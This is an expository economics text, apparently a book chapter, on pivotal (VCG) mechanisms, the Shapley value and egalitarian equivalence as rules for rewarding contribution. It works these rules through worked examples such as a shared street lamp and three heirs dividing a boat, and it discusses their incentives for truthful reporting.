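- In at least one situation, one of two equally talented people works harder and gets more.
- If one of two equally talented people gets more than the other, she still does so after other people change their effort, as long as the two keep theirs.

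Suppose that Una and Vic are equally talented, that Una works and Vic doesn't, and that Una gets more. The group also includes two people who can't produce anything however hard they try. Suppose one of them works as hard as Una and the other doesn't work. Una still gets more than Vic, so by equal pay for equal effort, the unproductive person who works gets more than the one who doesn't. If everyone else then stops working, output falls to zero, but the unproductive worker must still get more than her idle counterpart. Nobody who is idle may owe money, so her pay has to be positive even though there is no output to pay her from.

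When both members of the first pair work, the proof must also assume that nobody's pay is negative, as in the 2007 paper. Without this assumption, a perverse rule would meet all four conditions. It would share all income equally, but fine anyone who chose a middling level of effort and divide the fines among everybody. People who worked the most would then get more than those who worked a middling amount, and people who didn't work would never owe anything.

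Cappelen and Tungodden suggest that egalitarians who want to protect people's freedom may have to accept equal pay for all as the fair solution, and justify any departure from it by its effects on output. They also mention dropping the fourth condition instead, which looks like the better choice. That condition requires that effort be rewarded even when everyone who can produce anything has stopped working and there is no output to pay the reward from.

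Without that condition, pay can be proportional to effort. This rule gives equal pay for equal effort, pays more for longer hours whenever there is anything to share, and never leaves anyone owing money. In later work, Cappelen and Tungodden propose a generalised proportionality principle, under which each person gets the share of total income that she would have had if everyone had faced the average of all their opportunities. For the three potters, this again gives 22, 22 and 11.

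## Pivotal payments: a payoff equal to the surplus one adds

Unlike the other two rules, the pivotal mechanism has to rely on what people say they want, and the neighbours deciding about the street lamp all had a reason to exaggerate.

William Vickrey solved this problem for auctions in 1961. In his auction of identical items, a bidder who wins two items pays the sum of others' two highest losing bids. If those bids are 12 and 11, she pays 23, whatever she bid herself. Those bidders would have won the items without her, so she pays what her presence costs them. Ausubel and Milgrom write in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (2006) that economists largely ignored his discovery for a decade. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves then developed the same idea for public goods, in papers published in 1971 and 1973. The combined method works for any decision that people can value in money.

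### What an agent pays and what she keeps

Write vᵢ(d) for agent i's value for decision d. Let W be the highest total value that any decision gives to all the agents, and let W₋ᵢ be the highest total that any decision gives to everyone except i. If d* is the efficient decision, agent i pays

pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − the sum of vⱼ(d*) over all the other agents j.

This is the difference between what the others could have had without her and what they get now. Her payoff is her own value minus the payment:

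vᵢ(d*) − pᵢ = vᵢ(d*) + the sum of vⱼ(d*) over the others − W₋ᵢ = W − W₋ᵢ.

So her payoff is her last-place contribution. For the street lamp from the first section, W is 10 and the figures are:

| | Neighbour 1 | Neighbour 2 | Neighbour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the lamp | 30 | 20 | −40 |
| Best total for the others without her | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The others' total with the lamp | −20 | −10 | 50 |
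| Payment | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Payoff | 10 | 10 | −40 |

Neighbour 1 values the lamp more than neighbour 2 does, but they get the same payoff. The lamp would not be put up if either were absent, so each adds the entire surplus of 10. Neighbour 3 pays nothing, because the other two would put up the lamp without her, but she also gets no compensation for the light in her bedroom.

If we measure an agent's contribution by what she adds when she joins last, her payoff equals her contribution, so the mechanism satisfies the ranking condition, monotonicity and even proportionality. However, it does not balance the budget. The neighbours pay 30 in total, and this money has to leave the group, because a neighbour whose refund depended on her own report would have a reason to change it.

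### Why the truth is the best report

Suppose the others have made their reports, true or false, and agent i is choosing hers. If her report leads to decision d, her payoff is

vᵢ(d) + the sum of the others' reported values for d − W₋ᵢ.

The last term depends only on the others' reports, so she can't change it. Her report affects her payoff only through the choice of d, and she wants the d that maximises her true value plus the others' reported values. The mechanism picks the d that maximises her reported value plus the others' reported values. If she reports the truth, these two sums are the same, so the mechanism picks the best decision for her. No other report can give her a higher payoff, so the mechanism is strategy-proof.

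Neighbour 3 can still prevent the lamp by claiming a loss of 60, but she then has to pay the 50 that the other two lose, which is worse for her than the lamp. Neighbour 1 would still pay 20 if she reported 25 instead of 30, because her payment depends on the others' values. If she reported 15, there would be no lamp and she would lose her payoff of 10.

The argument still works if we replace W₋ᵢ with any other amount that depends only on the others' reports. Cavallo's *Fairness and Welfare in Division of Goods When Utility is Transferable* describes this larger family, called the Groves mechanisms. For example, we could give every neighbour an extra 100 and the truth would still be the best report. Truthfulness requires only that an agent who changes the decision gain or lose as much as the whole group does, so her payoff need not equal what she adds.

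The proof only shows that one person can't gain by lying alone. If neighbours 1 and 2 both report 100, neither report alone changes the decision, so they get their lamp without paying the 20 and the 10. The proof also assumes that people can bid up to their full value. Ausubel and Milgrom show that a bidder with a limited budget may have no report that is always best, even if the price never exceeds her budget.

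### Changing the decision and adding surplus

An agent is pivotal if its report changes the decision for the others. Liu and Zeng (2025), in *On the Merit Principle in Strategic Exchange*, infer from the payoff identity that "a pivotal agent always enjoys a higher payoff than any non-pivotal agent". Ties aside, this is true when a single object is for sale, because only the winner can be pivotal and the losers all get 0.

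Public projects are a harder test. Suppose a project is worth +10, +3 and −9 to three agents, compared with doing nothing. The values add up to 4, so the project goes ahead. Without agent 1 they would add up to −6, so she is pivotal and pays 6. The other two are not pivotal and pay nothing. The payoffs are 4, 3 and −9, so the pivotal agent gets the most.

If agent 1 instead values the project at only +4, the sum is −2 and the project doesn't go ahead. Without agent 3, the other two would have built it and gained 7, so agent 3 is pivotal and pays 7. The payoffs are 0, 0 and −7, so the pivotal agent gets the least. The payoff identity still holds, because agent 3's presence lowers the best total from 7 to 0.

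These figures set the value of doing nothing at zero. We could equally set the project's value at zero, which makes doing nothing worth −4, −3 and +9 to the three agents. The decision and the payments stay the same, but the payoffs become −4, −3 and 2, so agent 3 now has the highest payoff.

| Values of the project | Decision | Pivotal agent | Payoffs if doing nothing counts as zero | Payoffs if the project counts as zero |
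|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10, +3, −9 | Build | Agent 1 | 4, 3, −9 | −6, 0, 0 |
| +4, +3, −9 | Do nothing | Agent 3 | 0, 0, −7 | −4, −3, 2 |

The order reverses in the first project too, as it does in every yes-or-no decision without ties. If we count the rejected option as zero, the agents' values for the chosen option have a positive sum, m. If a pivotal agent were absent, the others would choose the rejected option and get 0, so her payoff is m. An agent who is not pivotal pays nothing and keeps her own value, which is less than m because the others' values sum to more than 0. Pivotal agents therefore get the most. If we count the chosen option as zero instead, everyone values the outcome at 0 and only pivotal agents pay, so they get the least.

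For yes-or-no decisions, then, Liu and Zeng's statement is always true when payoffs are measured from one baseline and always false when they are measured from the other. To rank the agents' payoffs, we have to choose a baseline, which depends on what people are entitled to. If agent 3 has a right to stop the second project, she has paid 7 to keep what was already hers, but if the other two have a right to build it, she has paid only 7 to avoid a loss of 9. Athanasiou and Valletta (2023) attribute the status quo's influence on collective decisions to entitlements, force of habit or inertia, but only entitlements give us a reason to use it as the baseline.

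We can compare two outcomes for one person without a baseline, as long as her values stay the same. Agent 3 values the two projects equally, and she is better off by 2 in the second case with either baseline. The proof of strategy-proofness uses only comparisons of this kind.

Even with an agreed baseline, the statement can fail when more than one thing is for sale. Suppose an estate sells a piano and a clock, and getting nothing counts as zero. Only Petra wants the piano, which is worth 100 to her. Quentin and Rosa want the clock, which is worth 10 to him and 9 to her. Petra doesn't change what anyone else gets, so she is not pivotal, pays nothing and has a payoff of 100. Quentin is pivotal, because Rosa would have had the clock without him. He pays 9 and has a payoff of 1.

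An agent's contribution is her own value for the decision minus the loss she causes the others. She is pivotal if that loss is positive, but we can't infer much about the size of her contribution from whether she is pivotal. Petra adds 100 to the surplus without affecting anyone else. Agent 3 in the second project overturns the decision and, if we count doing nothing as zero, lowers the surplus by 7.

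Petra's 100 also hardly counts as a reward for merit. Her enjoyment is a good reason to let her have the piano, but nobody else, including the seller, gains from her coming to the sale.

Ausubel and Milgrom give an example in which the measure looks unfair. Two bidders each win one of two identical items, and both value a single item at 12. A second item would add 1 to bidder 1's value and 8 to bidder 2's. Bidder 1 therefore pays 8 for keeping an item from bidder 2, who pays only 1. Their payoffs are 4 and 11, although they won the same thing and value it equally. Bidder 2 adds more to the surplus only because her rival has less use for a second item, and she seems to have done nothing to deserve the higher payoff.

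### Moulin's characterisations

Whatever the baseline, the pivotal mechanism leaves no agent worse off than if she had kept silent and let the others decide. The decision the others would have taken without her is still available when she takes part, so W is at least W₋ᵢ plus her value for that decision, and her payoff W − W₋ᵢ is at least that value.

Hervé Moulin used a lower bound of this kind to characterise the pivotal mechanism in 1986, according to *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Mechanisms for Public Decision with Money* (Hashimoto and Shiozawa, 2016). A strategy-proof mechanism that always takes the efficient decision, respects the bound and never needs outside money must be the pivotal mechanism. We can prove this in three steps for a public project that agents may value at any amount, positive or negative.

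1. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that a strategy-proof mechanism with efficient decisions must belong to Groves's family. Each agent therefore makes her pivotal payment minus a rebate that depends only on the others' reports.
2. The rebate can't be negative. An agent who doesn't care about the project has a pivotal payoff of 0, and the bound entitles her to at least 0. Since the rebate doesn't depend on her own report, it can't be negative for any other report of hers either.
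3. The rebate can't be positive. Suppose agent 3 in the second project got a rebate of 1 when the others report +4 and +3. She would also get it if she reported +20. But then all three would favour the project, nobody would be pivotal and nobody would pay anything. The 1 would have to come from outside.

Moulin also characterised the pivotal mechanism without requiring truthful reports. He kept efficient decisions, the lower bound and the ban on outside money, and added two conditions about rewards. An agent must not lose when her own valuations rise, or when somebody else comes to value the chosen decision more. Among the mechanisms that meet these conditions, the pivotal mechanism gives every agent the highest payoff. The first added condition is a milder version of monotonicity, so requiring rewards to rise with value can replace requiring truthful reports.

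These results assume that people may have any valuations. Nakamura (2019), in *Strategy-proof characterizations of the pivotal mechanisms on restricted domains*, works out whether Moulin's strategy-proof characterisations still hold for various narrower sets of valuations. The characterisations might fail in a sale, because the third step needs a report that makes everybody agree. Each bidder in a sale cares only about what she herself gets, so she cannot report a strong wish for someone else to have the clock. This leaves room for positive rebates, and Cavallo studies a mechanism that uses them to hand back much of the money.

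### When the payoffs can be funded

The agents' payoffs add up to the value of the decision minus what they pay. Their total payments are therefore

W − the sum of (W − W₋ᵢ) over all agents.

So the payoffs need no outside money exactly when the last-place contributions add up to no more than the total surplus. For the street lamp they add up to 10 + 10 − 40 = −20, which is 30 less than the surplus, and the neighbours pay 30 in total. A decision of this kind never causes a shortfall, because the others could make any decision without the agent, so they never owe her anything.

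The case is different if someone brings an option that the others don't have. *Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2025) gives an example in which Erik can write a paper at a cost of 4, and it would be worth 3 to Paul and 2 to William. The surplus is 1. The paper needs all three people, so each has a last-place contribution of 1, and their payoffs would have to total 3. Paul pays 2 and William pays 1. Erik has to receive 5 to be left with 1 after his costs, so an outsider must add 2. Even if everybody knows Erik's cost and he needs no incentive to report it, the 3 that Paul and William pay doesn't cover his cost of 4.

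Paul and William could agree beforehand to share the cost equally, as the neighbours did with the lamp. Then there is always enough money, but one of them may lose. If the paper were worth only 1.5 to William, they would still go ahead because together they would gain 0.5, but William would be 0.5 worse off than without the paper. Cavallo notes that nobody loses by taking part in the mechanism when no outcome has a negative value for anyone. Here, William's value for the paper is negative once his cost share is included, like agent 3's value for the projects.

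The shortfall disappears if Erik sells separate copies of a book. Suppose the first copy costs him 1 and the second 2, and a copy is worth 3 to Paul and 4 to William. The surplus is 4, of which Paul adds 1 and William adds 2. Each therefore pays 2, and their total payment of 4 more than covers the cost of 3.

The readers of the paper need each other, because neither would pay for it alone, whereas the readers of the book compete for the cheap copy. In general, if no agent adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it, each agent adds at least as much in any order of arrival as she would by arriving last. The amounts added in any order sum to the total surplus, so the last-place contributions sum to at most that total. If every agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one inside it, the last-place contributions sum to at least the total.

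Delacrétaz and colleagues also explain the shortfall in terms of prices. Suppose someone who knew everything set a personal price for each reader, so that Paul, William and Erik all wanted the paper to go ahead. Economists call these Lindahl prices. Paul's price can be at most 3 and William's at most 2, and they must add up to at least 4. Paul's price can therefore be as low as 2, but only if William pays 2, and William's can be as low as 1, but only if Paul pays 3. The pivotal mechanism charges each of them his lowest possible price, so together they pay only 3. Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that the budget balances only if there is a single possible combination of prices for the efficient decision.

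### Full appropriation in markets

Vickrey knew that a market with private information on both sides would need a subsidy. Suppose two buyers value a bicycle at 9 and 8, and two sellers each own one that they value at 5. Trading both bicycles creates a surplus of 4 + 3 = 7. The buyers add 4 and 3 to this surplus, so each pays 5. If either seller left, only the buyer with the higher value would get a bicycle and the surplus would fall to 4, so each seller adds 3 and must receive 5 + 3 = 8. The agency running the market would take in 10 and pay out 16, so it would need a subsidy of 6.

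If a third seller arrives with another bicycle that she values at 5, none of the three sellers adds anything, because another can always take her place. The buyers still add 4 and 3, which sum to the surplus of 7. Every trade takes place at a price of 5, and the budget balances.

In *Appropriation and Efficiency* (1995), Makowski and Ostroy call the match between private rewards and social contributions "full appropriation". They treat it as one of two keys to efficient markets. The other is an assumption that rules out failures to coordinate on which products to make. In *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism* (1992), they had contrasted the role of competitive prices in matching rewards to contributions with the standard view, which stresses that prices let people make their decisions separately. In *Appropriation In A Competitive Theory Of Value* (2012), they pointed out how closely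 full appropriation under perfect competition resembles the design of efficient mechanisms that induce people to report truthfully.

Full appropriation gives a precise version of the claim that markets pay people what they contribute, but it measures contributions one person at a time. The three sellers gain nothing from trade, although there would be no trade without them, because no single seller makes a difference alone. The same was true of the two locksmiths.

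### Bidders, sellers and the core

An auction is a cooperative game in which the seller is one of the players. A group that includes the seller is worth the highest total value its members can get by dividing the items among themselves, and any other group is worth 0. As in any cooperative game, no allocation in the core gives a player more than she adds when she joins after everyone else.

Ausubel and Milgrom show that a bidder's pivotal payoff is the highest she can get anywhere in the core. She gets it when she receives all the surplus she adds, the seller receives all the surplus the others could produce without her, and the other bidders receive nothing. This division is in the core because no group can do better on its own.

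The mechanism gives every bidder their highest core payoff, and the seller gets what is left. If the resulting division is in the core, it is the core division that all the bidders like best. Otherwise, the seller gets less than in any core division.

In one example, a government sells two radio licences. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and would pay up to $2 billion for it. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one licence and would each pay up to $2 billion for it. Bidders 2 and 3 win, for a total value of $4 billion. If either were absent, the highest possible total would be $2 billion, so each adds $2 billion, keeps that full amount as surplus and pays nothing. The government gives away both licences, although it could have sold them to bidder 1 for up to $2 billion.

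Bidders 2 and 3 need each other to outbid bidder 1. Bidder 2 adds nothing to a group of the government and bidder 1, but adds $2 billion once bidder 3 has joined. If bidder 1 were willing to pay $1 billion for each licence separately, bidder 2 would add $1 billion whether or not bidder 3 had joined. The two winners would then pay $1 billion each, and the division would be in the core.

More generally, Ausubel and Milgrom prove that the payoffs lie in the core, whichever bidders turn up, if and only if adding bidders to a group that includes the seller never increases what another bidder would add to it. This holds whenever the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another. Suppose there may be four or more bidders, and their values for separate items may simply add up. Then if even one bidder might not treat the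 items as substitutes, the others can have values that put the payoffs outside the core.

Paying bidders what they add can discourage them from adding more. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 could merge and make the pair of licences worth X more than $4 billion. As separate firms, they pay nothing and make a combined profit of $4 billion. As a single bidder, the merged firm would have to pay the $2 billion that bidder 1 loses, so the merger is profitable only if X is above $2 billion. A merger that creates $1 billion of new value would reduce their profit by $1 billion. Competition can also hurt the seller, since the government earns nothing when bidder 3 takes part but would earn $2 billion if bidder 3 stayed away.

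Ausubel and Milgrom (2002), in *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, propose an auction whose outcome is always in the core for the preferences that bidders report. If the items are substitutes for every bidder, truthful reporting is an equilibrium and the outcome is the same as in Vickrey's auction. For other preferences, Goeree and Lien (2016), in *Impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, show that if bidders' values are private and the pivotal payoffs are outside the core, no auction has an equilibrium that produces a core outcome.

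## One object and money: the rules on the same data

In an auction, the money goes to a seller who owns the item. When the bidders own the item jointly, they have to decide who gets the money as well as who gets the item. Suppose Greta, Hugo and Iris have inherited a boat in equal shares, and sole ownership is worth 10 to Greta, 6 to Hugo and 2 to Iris. The efficient decision is to give the boat to Greta, who can pay the others.

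The worth of a group is the highest valuation among its members. It is 10 for any group with Greta in it, 6 for Hugo with or without Iris, and 2 for Iris alone. Unlike the three workers, Hugo can't leave the group and still get his 6, because there is only one boat. Curello and Jindani (2026), in *Social choice with transfers*, call the most a group could get if it ignored everybody else its stand-alone claim. The three individual claims add up to 18, but there is only 10 to share.

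### Deriving the divisions

To find the Shapley value, we can divide the 10 into layers. Any of the three could get 2 from the boat, so they share the first 2 equally. Only Greta and Hugo could get the next 4, so they split it equally. Only Greta could get the last 4, so she gets all of it.

- Iris: 2/3
- Hugo: 2/3 + 2 = 8/3
- Greta: 2/3 + 2 + 4 = 20/3

Greta therefore takes the boat and pays 8/3 to Hugo and 2/3 to Iris.

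Under the pivotal mechanism, Greta pays 6, because Hugo would have gotten the boat without her. Hugo and Iris don't change the decision and pay nothing. The payoffs are 4, 0 and 0, and Greta's payment of 6 leaves the group.

Egalitarian equivalence in Pazner and Schmeidler's original sense requires us to choose a common reference bundle, and the payoffs must add up to 10. If the bundle is a sum of money m, everyone's payoff is m, so each gets 10/3. If it is the boat plus a sum m, the payoffs are 10 + m, 6 + m and 2 + m, so m is −8/3 and the payoffs are 22/3, 10/3 and −2/3. Iris then has to pay 2/3 even though she gives up her share of the boat.

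| | Greta | Hugo | Iris | Leaves the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | 10 | 6 | 2 | |
| Shapley value | 20/3 | 8/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Pivotal mechanism | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Egalitarian-equivalent, money alone | 10/3 | 10/3 | 10/3 | 0 |
| Egalitarian-equivalent, boat plus money | 22/3 | 10/3 | −2/3 | 0 |

### What the reference bundle decides

Thomson (2007) notes in *Fair Allocation Rules* that when people divide objects and money, there is one efficient egalitarian-equivalent division for each object that the reference bundle could contain. With a single boat, the reference bundle could contain either the boat or no boat.

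We get a whole range of divisions if the reference bundle can contain part of the boat's use, such as some weeks of every year. Let λ be that part, and suppose that everyone's value is proportional to time. An agent with valuation vᵢ then gets λvᵢ + m. Since the payoffs add up to 10 and the average valuation is 6, this equals

10/3 + λ × (vᵢ − 6).

So an agent who values the boat at one unit more than another gets a payoff λ higher. At λ = 0 all payoffs are equal, and at λ = 1 they differ by as much as the valuations do. The reference talent had the same role as λ in the income version of the rule, where it set the price of an hour's work. Hugo gets 10/3 at any λ, but only because his valuation is the average.

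The idea of a common bundle gives no reason to choose one λ over another. In *Fair Division of Manna*, a survey of the division of ordinary divisible goods, Moulin (2016) rejects rules with a fixed reference partly because the choice is "entirely arbitrary". He keeps the version in which the reference is a fraction of what is being divided. Here that is a fraction of the boat and no money, so λ is 5/9 and the payoffs are 50/9, 30/9 and 10/9, in proportion to the valuations. Depending on λ, egalitarian equivalence can produce equal payoffs, proportional payoffs or a payoff below zero for the same three people.

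Restrictions on payments can narrow the choice. *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (2025) considers the case in which agents may pay money but not receive it, and nobody may end up worse off than if they got and paid nothing. Hugo and Iris then both get 0. Because they value the boat differently, the reference bundle can't contain it and must be a payment of 0. Greta must be indifferent between that bundle and her own, so she pays her full value of 10 for the boat, and nobody gains anything from it.

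### Which versions of the principle hold

Greta adds at least as much as Hugo to every group, and Hugo at least as much as Iris. All four divisions in the table satisfy the weak ranking condition, and under all four rules an agent never loses when her own valuation rises and the others' stay the same. Stricter versions separate them:

| | Larger contributor gets strictly more | Strong monotonicity |
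|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes |
| Pivotal mechanism | No, Hugo and Iris tie | Yes |
| Egalitarian-equivalent, money alone | No, all tie | No |
| Egalitarian-equivalent, boat plus money | Yes | No |

With money alone as the reference, a fall in Greta's valuation from 10 to 7 lowers Hugo's payoff from 10/3 to 7/3, although he adds the same amount to every group as before. With the boat plus money as the reference, a rise in Hugo's valuation from 6 to 9 increases what Iris pays from 2/3 to 5/3, although her contributions haven't changed. The pivotal payoffs are proportional to last-place contributions, as they always are. Reward for effort doesn't apply because nobody in this example makes an effort.

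### The runner-up

The rules differ most on Hugo. He doesn't get the boat, and with Greta present he adds nothing to the total. The pivotal mechanism uses his valuation only to set Greta's payment and gives him nothing. The Shapley value pays him four times as much as Iris, because he adds value in the orders of arrival that put him before Greta. The Shapley value also gives him a reason to exaggerate his valuation.

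*Bargaining for Revenue Shares on Tree Trading Networks* (2013) objects to such payments in a case where a seller faces two buyers with values of 12 and 6. The Shapley value gives the seller 7, the winning buyer 4 and the losing buyer 1, which the paper calls "clearly an undesirable property". The objection is convincing there because the losing buyer owned nothing and did nothing. But Hugo owns a third of the boat, so he should get something for giving it up.

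It is harder to explain why Hugo should get more than Iris, who gives up the same share. Both end up with only money, so Iris would rather have Hugo's 8/3 than her own 2/3. Thomson points out that if nobody is to envy anybody else's bundle, everyone who doesn't get the object must receive the same amount, so Hugo can't get more than Iris for being the runner-up. In this example the amount must be at least 2, or Hugo would prefer Greta's bundle, and at most 10/3, or Greta would prefer his. The payoffs to Greta, Hugo and Iris can therefore range from 6, 2 and 2 to 10/3 each.

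Under Cavallo's mechanism, the runner-up can even get the lowest payoff. The mechanism returns to each agent a third of what the pivotal mechanism would have collected without her. It would have collected 2 without Greta, 2 without Hugo and 6 without Iris, so the payoffs become 14/3 for Greta, 2/3 for Hugo and 2 for Iris. Iris gets three times as much as Hugo, which violates even the weak ranking condition, and 8/3 in money still leaves the group.

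### Moulin's case for the Shapley value

Moulin (1992), in *An Application of the Shapley Value to Fair Division with Money*, judged efficient divisions of jointly owned goods by four conditions:

- Individual rationality: with n agents, each gets at least 1/n of what all the goods would be worth to her.
- The stand-alone test: no group gets more in total than its members could get from all the goods.
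- Resource monotonicity: nobody loses when there are more goods to divide.
- Population solidarity: a newcomer doesn't benefit some of the people already there at the expense of others.

The first condition guarantees Greta 10/3, Hugo 2 and Iris 2/3. The pivotal mechanism fails it for Hugo and Iris, and the egalitarian-equivalent rule with the boat plus money fails it for Iris. The Shapley value always meets it because each agent arrives first with probability 1/n, in which case she adds her whole valuation (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Fair Division by Contribution*). *Fair Division with money and prices* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2022) compares practical procedures for dividing commonly owned goods by the lowest payoff each guarantees.

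Equal payoffs fail the stand-alone test because Iris would get 10/3 for giving up a third of the boat, when owning all of it would be worth only 2 to her.

The other two conditions matter for a division that passes both of these tests, which is to run the pivotal mechanism and return the 6 in equal parts. This gives 6, 2 and 2. Suppose the three find a second, identical boat and nobody wants more than one, or suppose instead that Hugo was never an heir. The payoffs of Greta, Hugo and Iris are then:

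| | One boat | Two boats | One boat, no Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 20/3, 8/3, 2/3 | 28/3, 16/3, 4/3 | 9, –, 1 |
| Pivotal mechanism with equal rebates | 6, 2, 2 | 28/3, 16/3, 4/3 | 9, –, 1 |

With equal rebates, Iris loses 2/3 when the second boat becomes available. When Hugo arrives, she gains 1 and Greta loses 3. Under the Shapley value, everyone gains from the second boat, and Greta and Iris both lose when Hugo arrives.

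Moulin found that the four conditions are hard to combine in general, but the Shapley value meets all of them when the goods are close enough substitutes for everyone. This covers every case in which each person uses only one object. The Shapley value can fail to meet them all when goods complement each other. Suppose Greta and Hugo own a boat without a motor. Hugo likes rowing, so the boat is worth 6 to him with or without a motor, while Greta values it at 0 without a motor and at 10 with one. Hugo's Shapley value is 6 without the motor. If they find a motor, his value falls to 3 because Greta now values the boat too.

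### Monotonicity does the main work

Curello and Jindani give a different argument for the same division. They start from a list of options and what each option is worth to each person. In their main example, a government will build a power plant at one of two locations. Location A is worth 8 to city 1 and 2 to city 2, and location B is worth 2 to city 1 and 4 to city 2. The cities' separate claims are 8 and 4, and together they can get 10 from location A. The Shapley value of these claims gives 7 to city 1 and 3 to city 2, so the government builds at A and city 1 pays city 2 one unit.

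They prove that this is the only rule that meets six conditions. Efficiency, anonymity (the rule ignores people's names) and continuity are standard. A person who gets 0 from every efficient option must get 0, and the rule must be additive across independent problems. The last condition, monotonicity, is that a person must not lose when an option becomes better for her and nothing else changes.

These conditions resemble Shapley's own, but his theorem doesn't settle the matter, because a list of options contains more information than the claims of groups. A rule could also use weighted claims, in which one person's utility counts more than another's. For example, write x₁ and x₂ for what an option is worth to the two cities, and pay city 1

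½ × [the highest total + the highest value of 2x₁ + x₂ − the highest value of x₁ + 2x₂],

with the rest going to city 2. This rule meets the first five conditions. For the power plant it gives city 1 ½ × (10 + 18 − 12) = 8, so city 2 gets no compensation. Now suppose location B becomes worth 5 to city 1 instead of 2. The highest value of x₁ + 2x₂ rises from 12 to 13 and nothing else in the formula changes, so city 1's payoff falls to 7.5. It loses because an option has become better for it, which monotonicity forbids.

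The general proof uses the same idea. It considers a problem where everyone outside a group gets 0, and a claim that gives the group's members unequal weights. Curello and Jindani add options that raise this claim without raising the highest total. For each member and each new option, some old option is worse for that member and the same for everybody else. By monotonicity no member can lose, and the outsiders still get 0. The total hasn't changed, so nobody can gain either, and the weighted claim can't affect the payoffs. The argument doesn't work for equal weights, because raising such a claim would also raise the total. Payoffs can therefore depend only on the ordinary claims of groups, and the other conditions then lead to the Shapley value.

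Their monotonicity condition is weaker than the strong monotonicity in Young's theorem, since it covers only increases in what an option is worth to one person. They also need additivity, which Young does not, so anyone who rejects additivity can still reject their result.

Curello and Jindani also apply the rule to three siblings who inherit a house and value it at 300, 270 and 240. Their payoffs are 125, 95 and 80. Joint owners usually have a house valued, and one of them buys the others out at the market price. If that price is 240, the payoffs are 140, 80 and 80. The Shapley value gives the middle sibling 15 more than the buyout does, which is half the difference between her valuation and the price.

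### Is wanting something a merit?

Greta has done nothing for the others by liking boats. If merit means skill, work or sacrifice, it seems wrong to call her valuation a contribution. Her valuation in money may also be high just because she is rich. Moulin holds that when people differ in expensive tastes, handicaps or talents, who should get the bigger share depends on what they are responsible for. But even if Greta is responsible for her tastes, she may not deserve a reward for them.

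The usual reply is that the rules reward the surplus a person's presence creates, whatever its source. Bei and colleagues defend the Shapley value when a valuation measures what somebody produces with a resource, such as when research projects compete for funds. They distinguish this from valuations that measure only how much she likes the resource. Thomson similarly compares receiving an object to getting a chance to produce. If the three heirs fish for a living and the valuations are their profits from the boat, Greta's 10 reflects something she can do.

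But the reply doesn't justify all of Greta's Shapley payoff, even in the fishing case. Her presence raises the total from 6 to 10, a surplus of 4, but she gets 20/3. The remaining 8/3 comes from Hugo and Iris, who would get 5 and 1 without her but get 8/3 and 2/3 with her. She can claim that part as a co-owner of the boat, but not as a reward for surplus she creates. If she were a stranger who wanted to buy the boat, she could pay the two owners 6 and keep 4.

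The reply also doesn't explain why Hugo gets more than Iris, since neither adds anything once the others are there. A better reason is that he gives up more when Greta takes the boat. People can accept the difference as compensation for his greater loss without thinking that he has contributed anything.

This kind of compensation disadvantages an owner who has no use for the object. If Iris valued the boat at 0, the Shapley value would give her nothing for her third of it. This matters less when the owners can sell the object, because nobody's valuation is below the sale price and everyone gets at least an equal share of that price. But an heir who doesn't want something that can't be sold, such as the right to use a family grave, would have to give up her share for free.

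## Truthful reports, balanced budgets and pay by contribution

So far everyone has known what the boat is worth to each heir. Suppose now that only Greta knows her value is 10, only Hugo knows his is 6 and only Iris knows hers is 2, so the division has to rely on their reports. Of the four rules we applied to the boat, only the pivotal mechanism is strategy-proof. Under each of the others, at least one heir can gain by lying.

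### What the heirs gain by lying

Under the Shapley value, Greta pays Hugo a third of Iris's valuation plus half the difference between his valuation and hers. If Hugo reports 9 instead of 6, that difference rises from 4 to 7 and he gets 1.5 more. He loses nothing by lying, because he wasn't going to get the boat. Iris can gain even more by reporting 9, which makes her the runner-up. Greta has no reason to lie, since the price she pays depends only on what the other two report.

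If the egalitarian-equivalent rule uses money alone as the reference, only Greta has a reason to lie. Everyone gets a third of the highest report, so she owes the others 6.67 in total. By reporting 6.1, she still gets the boat but pays only 4.07. If the reference is the boat plus money, exaggerating is again profitable.

| Rule | Lie | Payoff from the truth | Payoff from the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
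| Shapley value | Hugo reports 9 | 2.67 | 4.17 |
| Shapley value | Iris reports 9 | 0.67 | 3.50 |
| Egalitarian-equivalent, money alone | Greta reports 6.1 | 3.33 | 5.93 |
| Egalitarian-equivalent, boat plus money | Hugo reports 9 | 3.33 | 5.33 |

A reference bundle between these two still rewards misreporting. If it contains a fraction λ of the boat, a loser gains (2/3) × λ for every unit she adds to her report, and the winner saves (2/3) × (1 − λ) for every unit she takes off hers. Changing λ therefore reduces one incentive to misreport only by increasing the other by the same amount.

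These lies are risky for someone who has to guess the other valuations. If Hugo reports 12 under the Shapley value, he gets the boat, pays 5.33 and is left with 0.67. A wrong guess can also lead to a bad decision. If Greta believes Hugo's valuation is 5 and reports 5.5 under the money-only rule, Hugo gets the boat and the group loses 4.

### Why the runner-up's valuation can't affect his pay

In a Groves mechanism, each agent's payoff is the group's total value plus an amount that depends only on the others' reports, which, as we saw, makes the truth the best report. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved the converse, that if a mechanism always takes the efficient decision and truth is always the best report, it must be a Groves mechanism. Their proof assumed that people could have a very wide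 range of valuations. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that much narrower ranges are enough.

Suppose the extra amount could also depend on the agent's own report. Her payoff would then have two parts, the group's total and the extra amount. Telling the truth maximises the first part, and near a maximum a small change makes almost no difference. So if the extra amount rose steadily with her report, she would exaggerate slightly, because that would increase the second part while barely reducing the first. The extra amount therefore can't change with her report.

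The argument works only if small lies are possible. Holmström requires that any possible valuation can be changed smoothly into any other, passing only through possible valuations. This holds whenever every weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible, as when the boat could be worth any amount from 0 upwards.

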